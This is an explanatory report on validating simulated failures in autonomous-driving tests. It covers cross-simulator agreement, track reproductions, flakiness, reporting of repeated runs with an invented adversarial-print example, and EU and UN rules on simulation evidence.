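*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* introduces the term *simulator-agnostic* for a failure that also occurs in another simulator with equivalent capabilities. The researchers used three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, and assumed that a failure in all three was a true defect in the driving software.

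The tests used three neural networks that steer a car along generated roads using camera images. DAVE-2 and ViT predict steering commands directly, while TCP also uses a planned path. A run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two other simulators.

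The researchers compared ordinary searches in one simulator with their own method, MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators and favours roads that produce failures in both. They then sampled the failures and ran each road five times in every simulator the search had not used, accepting a failure only if all these runs failed. On average, 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches met this standard, compared with 70% for MultiSim.

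The comparison favours MultiSim, whose failures had to recur in only five runs. A failure from a search in one simulator had to recur in ten, five in each of the other two simulators. A road that caused a failure in 90% of runs in every simulator would pass the five-run check 59% of the time and the ten-run check 35% of the time. Part of the gap between 47% and 70% could therefore come from the number of reruns.

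How well two simulators predicted failures in the third also depended on the network. Of the failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey, 99% recurred in all five Udacity runs for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. A tester who validates a pair of simulators with one network could easily overestimate how well the pair works for another.

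*Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a method that runs separate searches in two simulators and prioritizes failures on which they agree. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual model of a particular physical system, better than either simulator alone. The predictions were therefore checked against another simulation.

### Detailed and simplified simulation

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, paired detailed simulators with faster, much less detailed ones. They ran Autoware Mini, a compact ADS, in CARLA, where it detected objects by lidar, and in a simple simulator that gave it the true positions of all objects. They also ran FrenetiX, a motion planner, in BeamNG and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad. Across 592 scenarios, the paired simulators gave the same pass/fail result in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

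These rates are weak evidence of whether failures transfer, because most scenarios passed in both simulators. If one simulator reports failures in 20% of scenarios and another in 3%, and the two sets of failures are unrelated, the simulators will still agree on about 78% of scenarios. In the experiment, both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten of the 592. Most disagreements were failures that appeared only in the detailed simulator. Therefore, fewer than one in seven failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the simplified one.

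Six searches for dangerous cut-ins in the simple simulator ran 3,675 scenarios but found no failures that were confirmed in CARLA. Searches in CARLA found an average of 129 failures each, using about 320 runs.

SimFusion predicts from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. It uses the fast simulator when agreement is likely and the detailed one otherwise. The best classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86 for Autoware Mini's two kinds of scenario and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If these scores are for predicting agreement, they are unimpressive, because always predicting agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini overall and 0.77 for FrenetiX.

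The classifiers were still useful. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. But when Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for Autoware Mini's emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of a pass in the detailed one.

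A simulator that gives the driving system the true positions of objects bypasses perception, so it cannot confirm a perception failure. It can still serve as a control to check whether a collision depends on the detector missing a pedestrian.

### Shared flaws and chance disagreement

A failure that recurs in a second simulator is strong evidence of a real defect only if the two simulators are unlikely to share flaws. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, of which 50 are real defects and 50 come from flaws in the simulator. A second simulator reproduces 45 of the real defects, or 90%. If its flaws are unrelated to those of the first, it might also reproduce 10% of the false failures, or 5, so 90% of the failures found in both simulators are real. But if half of the false failures come from a flaw that both simulators share, the second one reproduces all 25 of those and 10% of the other 25,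 and only 62% of the failures found in both are real.

The simulators in the MultiSim study had a lot in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, whereas BeamNG models how the car deforms. The researchers also matched the roads and scenery across all three and trained each network on images from all three. Matching the scenes removes trivial causes of disagreement but makes the simulators less independent. A bend too sharp for any car at that speed would cause a failure in all three, even with perfect steering software. The study included no tests on a real car, so the assumption that agreement between simulators means a true defect remains untested.

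Single runs in two simulators can disagree even when the scenario has the same failure rate in both. If that rate is 50%, the runs will disagree half the time, and if it is 20%, they will disagree 32% of the time. A tester who sees one failure and one pass therefore can't tell whether the simulators differ.

Repeated runs in each simulator help to distinguish a real difference between the simulators from chance. Five failures out of five in one simulator and none out of five in the other give a p-value of 0.8% in Fisher's exact test, so a real difference is likely. Four failures out of five in one and one out of five in the other give 21%, which is compatible with the same failure rate in both.

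The MultiSim team checked for flakiness by driving 16 ordinary roads ten times in each simulator. The car never failed, and its largest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres between runs. But a variation of that size could change the result on a road where the car normally strays by two metres. The team also trained a classifier to predict when simulators would disagree. For DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements fell mainly between groups of passing and failing roads, where small differences within one simulator would also matter most.

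Flakiness is a less convincing explanation for the SimFusion results. Each scenario apparently ran once per simulator for the agreement figures, so chance may have produced some disagreements. But if the simulators had equal failure rates and differed only by chance, about as many failures would occur only in one as only in the other. Instead, far more occurred only in the detailed simulators.

### Apollo on a test track

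In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce simulated failures on a closed test track in California. They built a virtual copy of part of the track in LGSVL, tested Apollo 3.5 there, and then used the same software to drive a Lincoln MKZ on the real track. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. On the real track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

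The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scene, varying when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she waited. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in about 2% of cases. They chose seven versions to test on the track: two unsafe ones (F), three safe ones with settings close to those of unsafe runs (M) and two safe ones with settings close only to those of other safe runs (S).

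| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58 and 2.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 and 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05 and 8.48 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50 and 7.85 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 and 9.00 m |

Five of the eight track runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other tests, 14 were safe. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.9% for this difference, so the simulator probably helped identify dangerous tests. The calculation overstates the evidence somewhat, because the 23 runs come from only seven tests. The 95% Wilson interval for five failures in eight runs is also wide, from 0.31 to 0.86.

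The two unsafe tests came from the main cluster of simulated failures. The researchers avoided another group of failures because those tests were hard to stage with their equipment. Failures from a cluster may transfer better than isolated ones, since a small error in the dummy's timing is less likely to make the test safe.

The car's position varied slightly between repeated track runs, and so did the dummy's timing, because a person started it when a countdown ended. These differences explain some of the spread in the results. A single track run would have been misleading. In M2, for example, the smallest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres.

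The causes of the failures also varied. Fremont and colleagues examined Apollo's logs from the track and attributed the collision in F1 to perception, which had missed the dummy for at least a second. They attributed the other unsafe run of F1 to planning. In F2, they attributed one failure to a wrong prediction and two to planning. Both tests reproduced an unsafe distance, in five of eight runs overall, but only one of those five failures would support a claim that the detector misses this pedestrian.

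To compare the reality gap with ordinary variation, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timing from the track. They aligned the car's trajectories in time and measured the average gap between them. The gap between simulation and reality was about three and a half to six times as large as the gap between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator misrepresented a slight uphill slope.

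### Fifteen runs of two scenarios

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to propose dangerous situations, then adjusted the background traffic in CARLA to make them more dangerous. They also staged two similar situations on a closed road with a real automated car and repeated each 15 times.

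| Situation | Failure | Share of runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction | The car does not react in time | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 0.48 to 0.89 |
| A scooter accelerates towards a car turning left | The car does not change its path | 60% (9 of 15) | 0.36 to 0.80 |

The results establish that this car often failed in both situations. For the scooter, however, the true rate could be well below one half.

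The experiment by Liu and colleagues tested whether similar situations are difficult for another vehicle, but it could not establish whether any particular simulated failure would recur. The simulated and road tests used different driving systems and measured different outcomes. The simulated tests mainly used three systems that had learned by trial and error, and counted collisions. The road tests used a commercial car with unidentified software and counted late or missing reactions. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they call them "definitive, physical-world evidence" that their scenarios reveal real risks.

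The cause of the failures is also unclear. The car may have detected the pedestrian late because of the obstruction, or it may react slowly to all pedestrians. Fifteen more runs with the pedestrian in plain view would help distinguish these explanations.

### Real camera images

Testers can check a perception error on real images without staging a near-collision. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five object detectors on a stop sign. In CARLA, a car approached the sign at a constant 48 km/h in various weather conditions. Sometimes another object hid part of the sign, or the researchers altered the sign itself. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's calculated stopping distance on a dry road.

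When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. With an altered sign in clear weather, average confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance.

The researchers then made a limited number of drives with a camera on a real vehicle, matching the simulation's settings to the real conditions as closely as they could. They used these drives as a qualitative check and found that perception became worse in the ways they expected from the simulation. This supports the direction of the effects more than the exact distances. The simulated car kept a constant speed whatever the detectors found, so the simulations tested only perception, not whether a complete ADS would drive past the sign.

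### Choosing a check

Some test set-ups fall between pure simulation and a full road test. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares two of them with simulation and real driving. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves but responds to simulated surroundings. Mixed-reality testing combines real and virtual surroundings. These set-ups help to locate the cause of a discrepancy. If a real car fails when it receives simulated images but not when it receives real ones, the rendering is more likely to be the cause than the brakes.

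| Check | What it adds to identical repetition | What it may mean if the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Second detailed simulator | Different rendering, physics and sensor models | One of these caused the failure, or the scenario changed in the conversion |
| Simulator with true object positions | A test of whether the failure needs a perception error | Perception contributed, or the simplified physics changed the outcome |
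| Detector on real images | Real light, materials and camera | The simulated images caused the detection error |
| Real car with simulated surroundings | Real steering, brakes and on-board computer | Simulated vehicle physics or timing caused the failure |
| Full test on a track | The whole system in real conditions | Any of the above, or inexact staging |
| Another team | Independent code, settings and measurements | The original set-up contained an error or an unreported condition |

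The explanations in the last column are worth considering only after enough repetitions to rule out chance. Five passes in a row in the second simulator are strong evidence of a difference between the simulators if the scenario failed in 90% of runs in the first, but not if it failed in 20%.

Replication can take a lot of work even without a real car. Moving PeVi's tests to Pro-SiVIC required considerable engineering during a two-month research visit. For the Apollo tests, about eight people spent half a day setting up the track and another half day completing around 25 runs.

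For an adversarial print, it makes sense to photograph the real print first and run the detector on the images, which could rule out a rendering error before anyone books a track. At the pace of the Apollo tests, a day on the track would then allow 12 runs with the print and 12 with ordinary clothes. Five failures with the print and none without it would give a p-value of about 4%.

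## How to report repeated runs from a simulator

Another team can repeat a failure only if the original report describes the test in enough detail to rebuild it. Most readers will never try, so they have to judge from the report alone how often the car failed and whether the attack caused the failures.

### What a reader needs to know

| Item to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Versions of the simulator, ADS and test script; processor and GPU | Faults and timing differ between versions and between machines |
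| Timing mode and time step | Outside synchronous mode, a slow computer can cause the failure |
| Seeds, and whether they reproduce a run | A fixed seed often leaves other variation in place |
| What stayed fixed and what varied | Identical repetitions measure one exact scene; varied ones test its neighbours |
| Runs attempted, valid and discarded, with the rule for discarding | Selective discarding can create or hide an effect |
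| Failures over valid runs for each scenario | An average can mix scenarios that always fail with others that never do |
| An interval for each failure rate | Three failures in three runs and 30 in 30 both give 100% |
| Results for the same scene without the attack | The car might crash there anyway |
| The oracle and its threshold | A different threshold can turn the same runs from passes into failures |
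| Traces or videos of passing and failing runs | Readers can check the verdicts and look for the cause |

A version number should identify the exact build that ran. Osikowicz and colleagues name the releases of CARLA, the CARLA Leaderboard software and TransFuser++, because all three affect the result. For a neural network, the report should also identify the file of trained weights. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems. One, an engineer in the UK, pointed out that a model built in a framework such as PyTorch may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a car's computer. A simulated failure of the original model may therefore not apply to the version in the car, so the report should state which version the simulator ran.

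The hardware description can be short. Amini and colleagues give the processor and memory of their test machine in one sentence. A report on a perception test should also give the GPU model, since a different model may add numbers in a different order. It should also say how many simulations shared the machine, since the paths of CARLA's vehicles differed more between runs when the machine was under load.

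The tester should list each random seed with the program it controls, because the common statement "We fixed the random seed" is of little use to a reader. The tester should then start two runs with the same seeds, compare the traces, and report when and by how much they differed. A test whose runs match until the first collision is very different from one whose runs are 4 cm apart before the car brakes. The report should also include any starting positions that the script drew at random.

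The report should give the number of scenarios tried in the search that found the failure. A collision from a search of 12,000 scenarios is much more likely to be a fluke than one from a search of 12, even though the two look identical in a video. The failure rate should exclude the run that discovered the failure.

The report should define the oracle precisely, including how it treats a run in which the car never arrives. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in collision detection, so testers using it should also calculate the distances from the logged positions.

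Videos are most useful in pairs, because a video of a single crash cannot show when two runs diverge. Osikowicz and colleagues published recordings of replays of their five flakiest CARLA scenarios and all three flaky MetaDrive scenarios with their data. For the motorway cut-in, they printed frames from two replays in two rows, at one-second intervals, so that a reader can compare them. For a perception test, the video should include the detector's boxes. It also helps to choose the recordings by a simple rule, such as the first pass and the first failure in each condition, because testers are otherwise likely to pick the most dramatic crash.

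### Acknowledge, prepare, check and respond

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who tests driving software in a simulator:

1. Acknowledge that the simulator may be flaky, and allow time for checks when planning the experiment. Most CARLA studies report no flaky results, which Osikowicz and colleagues put down to researchers being unaware of the problem.
2. Prepare by installing the latest release and running the determinism tests that come with it. If those tests switch on a deterministic mode or set particular seeds, the main experiment should do the same.
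3. Check for flakiness before the main experiment by running a random sample of scenarios several times each. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes a run, this takes 25 hours.
4. Respond to what the check finds. Ideally, the tester runs every scenario in the main experiment several times and compares the results with a statistical test. To compare two test generators, for example, the tester could run each generated scenario ten times and also repeat the generation itself.

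The 25-hour estimate depends heavily on the driving software. At the average run durations Amini and colleagues measured, 300 runs would take seven and a half hours for CARLA's built-in driver, 28 hours for Pylot and 60 hours for Transfuser.

This check is good at detecting a badly flaky set-up. If 43.6% of scenarios are flaky, as in the CARLA tests, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include several. The check is less reliable when flaky scenarios are uncommon. A random sample of 30 would include no flaky scenarios 14% of the time at Pylot's rate of 6.4% for distance to other vehicles, and 91% of the time at MetaDrive's rate of 0.3%. Even when the sample includes many flaky scenarios, it gives only a rough estimate of their overall share. If 13 of the 30 are flaky, the 95% exact interval for that share runs from about 25% to 63%.

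Ten runs are also far too few to estimate the failure rate of a single scenario precisely, since five failures in ten leave an interval from 19% to 81%. The rule of thumb is a screening test, and citing it as the reason for running each attack ten times is a misreading. Estimating a failure rate near one half to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs of that scenario.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest more runs for scenarios that vary a lot. The number of runs should be at least twice the number of different behaviours observed, so a scenario that shows seven behaviours in ten runs needs at least 14 runs. This rule suits their measure, which treats every combination of violation counts as a separate behaviour. A pass/fail oracle has only two possible results, so the rule would call for at most four runs and never give a tester a reason to go beyond ten.

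For adversarial tests, the choice of the 30 scenarios matters more than their number. Random traffic scenes contain few close calls, so the sample should include scenes with the attack switched on. The tester should choose all the scenarios before seeing any results, because a sample of known failures would exaggerate the flakiness.

### Whether to discard flaky failures

Researchers disagree about how to handle flaky tests, such as one in which the car hits the pedestrian in two of ten identical runs. Amini and colleagues want to keep nearly all flaky results. Some researchers would drop such a scenario as noise. Birchler and colleagues, for example, removed flaky tests from the data for SDC-Scissor. Others, according to Amini and colleagues, restrict what can vary in a scenario so that fewer tests are flaky.

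The case for discarding flaky tests is strongest when developers use the tests to check whether a software change caused a new failure, because a flaky test can fail without any change. If a company reruns 100 scenarios every night and each fails 5% of the time, about five will fail each night, mostly different ones, even if nobody has changed the software. Developers soon learn to ignore such failures. Flaky results also make poor training data, because a classifier like SDC-Scissor's learns from whichever result the test happened to produce. Some simulated failures also could not happen on a real road, such as the run in which the streets disappeared beneath the car.

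One argument for keeping flaky failures is that discarding them would throw away many real findings. For Pylot, it would leave only two of the 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle at least once, and would wrongly suggest that the system is safe. Glitches are a weak reason to discard whole scenarios, since only one of the 40 flaky tests that Amini and colleagues watched showed anything physically impossible.

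A rare simulated failure may also point to a real hazard. At a failure rate of 2%, a fleet that meets the same situation 10,000 times would have 200 collisions. This assumes that the simulator varies in the same way as the road, which there is little reason to expect. Identical runs vary because of factors such as the order in which threads finish, while road conditions vary because of pedestrians, light and tyres. Two collisions in ten identical runs are good evidence that tiny differences can decide the outcome of this scene, but poor evidence that one car in five would crash on a real street. The sensible next step is to repeat the test, varying the pedestrian's timing and position about as much as they vary between real pedestrians.

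Much of the dispute goes away once the purpose is clear. A company can take flaky scenarios out of its nightly alarm and still keep them on a list of possible hazards. For a published failure rate, what matters is why the result of a particular run changed:

| Cause | What to do with the run |
|---|---|
| The scene broke physical laws or did not take place as described | Discard it and report the number |
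| The oracle recorded the wrong verdict | Correct the verdict from the log and keep the run |
| Data reached the ADS late only because the simulator was slow | Discard it, fix the timing mode and rerun every condition |
| A background vehicle lost control for no physical reason | Discard it and report the number |
| The controller of the ADS became unstable | Keep it, unless the simulator fed the controller impossible data |
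| Traffic, images, sampling or message order differed slightly | Keep it |
| Unknown | Keep it and describe it as unexplained |

This rule removes only individual runs, not whole scenarios whose results disagree. If a scenario passes in some valid runs and fails in others, its failure rate is the finding.

The tester has to apply the rule to passes as well as failures. Suppose a scenario fails in 10 of 30 runs, and glitches affect one in five passes and one in five failures. A tester who reviews only the failures will discard two of them and report 8 failures in 28 runs, or 29%. A tester who reviews every run will also discard four passes and report 8 in 24, or 33%. The error is modest here, but it grows with the share of glitches and always makes the system look safer. An attacker who reviews only the passes makes the opposite error and overstates the failure rate. A script that checks every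 log for missing pedestrians or impossible speeds, without access to the verdict, avoids both errors.

### One claim, rewritten

An invented report might say, "The attack caused a collision, reproduced three times." The three collisions could have come from three reruns or from forty. The report gives no results for the same scene without the attack, so the car may have crashed there regularly. It also doesn't show whether the detector contributed to the crash. A full report of the same finding, also with invented numbers, might read as follows.

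> The test team searched 400 scenarios, running each once, and found 12 collisions. They selected one in which the detector had missed the pedestrian. The counts below exclude the original run. In this scenario, the car drives at 40 km/h and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead. The team used CARLA 0.9.15 in synchronous mode with steps of 0.05 seconds. Version 2.4 of the ADS drove the car using a front camera. All runs took place one at a time on one computer; the scenario file lists its processor, GPU and driver versions. Start positions, weather and all seeds stayed the same, but the car's position before braking still differed by up to 4 cm between runs. The team decided in advance on 30 valid runs per condition and alternated the conditions. A script with no access to the verdicts discarded a run if the simulator crashed or the pedestrian did not appear. A run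 failed if the distance between the bounding boxes of the car and the pedestrian, calculated from the log, reached zero. In every other valid run, the car reached its destination.

| Condition | Attempted | Discarded | Collisions / valid runs | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial print | 32 | 2 | 18 / 30 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| Plain coat | 31 | 1 | 4 / 30 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| Adversarial print, but the later modules receive her true position | 30 | 0 | 2 / 30 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

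> In this simulated scene, the car hit the pedestrian more often when she wore the print than when she wore a plain coat (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0004). Collisions were rare when the car was given her true position, so late or missed detection probably explains most of the increase. The team has not tested the print in other scenes, in another simulator or on a real car. The logs of all 93 runs are available, with videos of the first pass and the first collision in each condition.

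At five minutes a run, the whole experiment takes less than eight hours, about a third as long as the 30-scenario check.

The new version omits the claim that the attack caused a particular collision. The car also hit the pedestrian in four runs with the plain coat, so about four of the 18 collisions with the print would probably have happened without it, and nobody can tell which ones. The experiment does support the claim that the print raised the collision rate from roughly 13% to 60% in this scene.

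Because the report lists the discarded runs, a reader can check whether they could change the conclusion. At worst for the claim, both discarded runs with the print would have been passes and the discarded run with the plain coat would have been a collision. There would then be collisions in 18 of 32 runs with the print (56%) and 5 of 31 with the plain coat (16%), and the conclusion would still hold.

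Few people read beyond the abstract, so it needs the same care as the full report. A sentence such as "In one CARLA scene, the print raised collisions from 4 to 18 in 30 runs" is no longer than most sentences in an abstract. The broader claim that "the print makes automated cars hit pedestrians" would need tests in many more scenes, with several driving systems and on real vehicles.

### What driving companies do

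Song and colleagues interviewed nine people at nine companies in six countries, most of them large vehicle manufacturers. One of them, a system tester at a Chinese manufacturer, described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Investigating such a failure often requires the testing team, the owners of the affected system and outside suppliers to work together. None of the nine knew of a good general solution. The tester was describing failures in testing as a whole, so some may have involved real vehicles rather than simulators.

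Missing data makes such failures harder to explain. An engineer at another Chinese manufacturer had trouble getting complete logs, particularly from vehicles in other regions, where someone may have to transfer the data by hand and national rules may restrict its export. Without the log, a tester cannot sort a failure by cause and would have to count it as unexplained under the rule above. Faults in software, hardware or their integration also interrupt tests and force repeated restarts, so discarded runs are normal in industrial testing too.

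Companies differ in how they decide that they have tested enough. An engineering manager in Belgium compares results with requirements that the company sets before a test campaign begins. Two others rely partly on experience when it is unclear whether testing is sufficient, and sometimes testing stops because time or equipment is limited. For repeated runs, it is better to set the stopping criterion beforehand, because a team that decides as it goes may stop when the results look good.

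Certification creates a similar problem. Two interviewees explained that a car that fails a certification test may have to repeat it later. A car that fails a scenario 30% of the time has a 91% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, even if the engineers change nothing. A certificate based on the second attempt is therefore hard to interpret unless the record includes the first.

Outsiders seldom see these records. The head of a small Japanese company complained that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Some interviewees thought common standards could improve this without forcing companies to reveal proprietary systems. Companies could report most of the items in the first table on those terms, because a failure count, a time step or a collision threshold reveals little about how the software works.

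The study had only nine participants, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. It shows that failures nobody can reproduce are a practical problem in at least one large company, but not how common such failures are.

### What EU rules require

Manufacturers who want to sell a fully automated vehicle in the EU need approval under the 2022 regulation, and they may use simulation as part of their evidence. One part of the regulation sets out how the European Commission expects them to show that a simulator is credible. Several of its requirements resemble the reporting items above:

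- The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation software that produced data for certification, and must be able to trace each output to its version and set-up.
- It must estimate numerical errors, including rounding errors, and keep them small enough not to affect the validation.
- It must vary the model's inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
- It must justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results.
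- It must work out how uncertainty in the inputs and models carries through to the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The authority may also carry out physical tests.

The main repeatability requirement is that stochastic models have a stated variance and can be re-executed deterministically. If an authority applied this to a whole simulator, the CARLA set-up of Osikowicz and colleagues would fail, because repeated runs diverged in every scenario. But the requirement covers models that are random by design and does not mention unintended variation, such as the effects of thread order or start-up. A broader duty to describe the expected variability of the simulator's results arguably covers such variation.

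The same part of the regulation sets no minimum number of repetitions and no limit on the share of flaky scenarios. It mentions "multiple repetitions" only as one way to estimate important inputs. A manufacturer could therefore meet much of the wording with a well-documented simulator and a single run of each scenario, although an authority that takes the rules on uncertainty seriously should ask for more.

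The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left these simulation rules unchanged. It mainly adds technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It is a step towards unlimited production of cars with this function, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment entered into force on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

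### What UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules because countries approve vehicles in different ways.

One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, report that it was adopted on 24 June and expect Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years. The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will take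 effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both sets of rules rely less on fixed test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Under this approach, the manufacturer largely chooses its own evidence, and the assessor must judge whether a simulated result supports the manufacturer's claim about it. An assessor would have good reason to ask for failure counts and discarded runs.

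The negotiation documents emphasise what a simulator is suitable for. A proposal of 10 June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An explanatory proposal from the European Commission in April, also listed there, notes that assessors may run their own confirmatory tests in a simulator if the tests stay within its scope and capability. Under these proposals, a simulator suitable for testing a planner could still be unsuitable for testing whether a camera system detects a dark coat.

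Detailed guidance on interpreting the UN rules is still a draft. In September 2026, the working party on automated vehicles asked the forum to discuss it at the November session and consider adopting it at the March 2027 session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).
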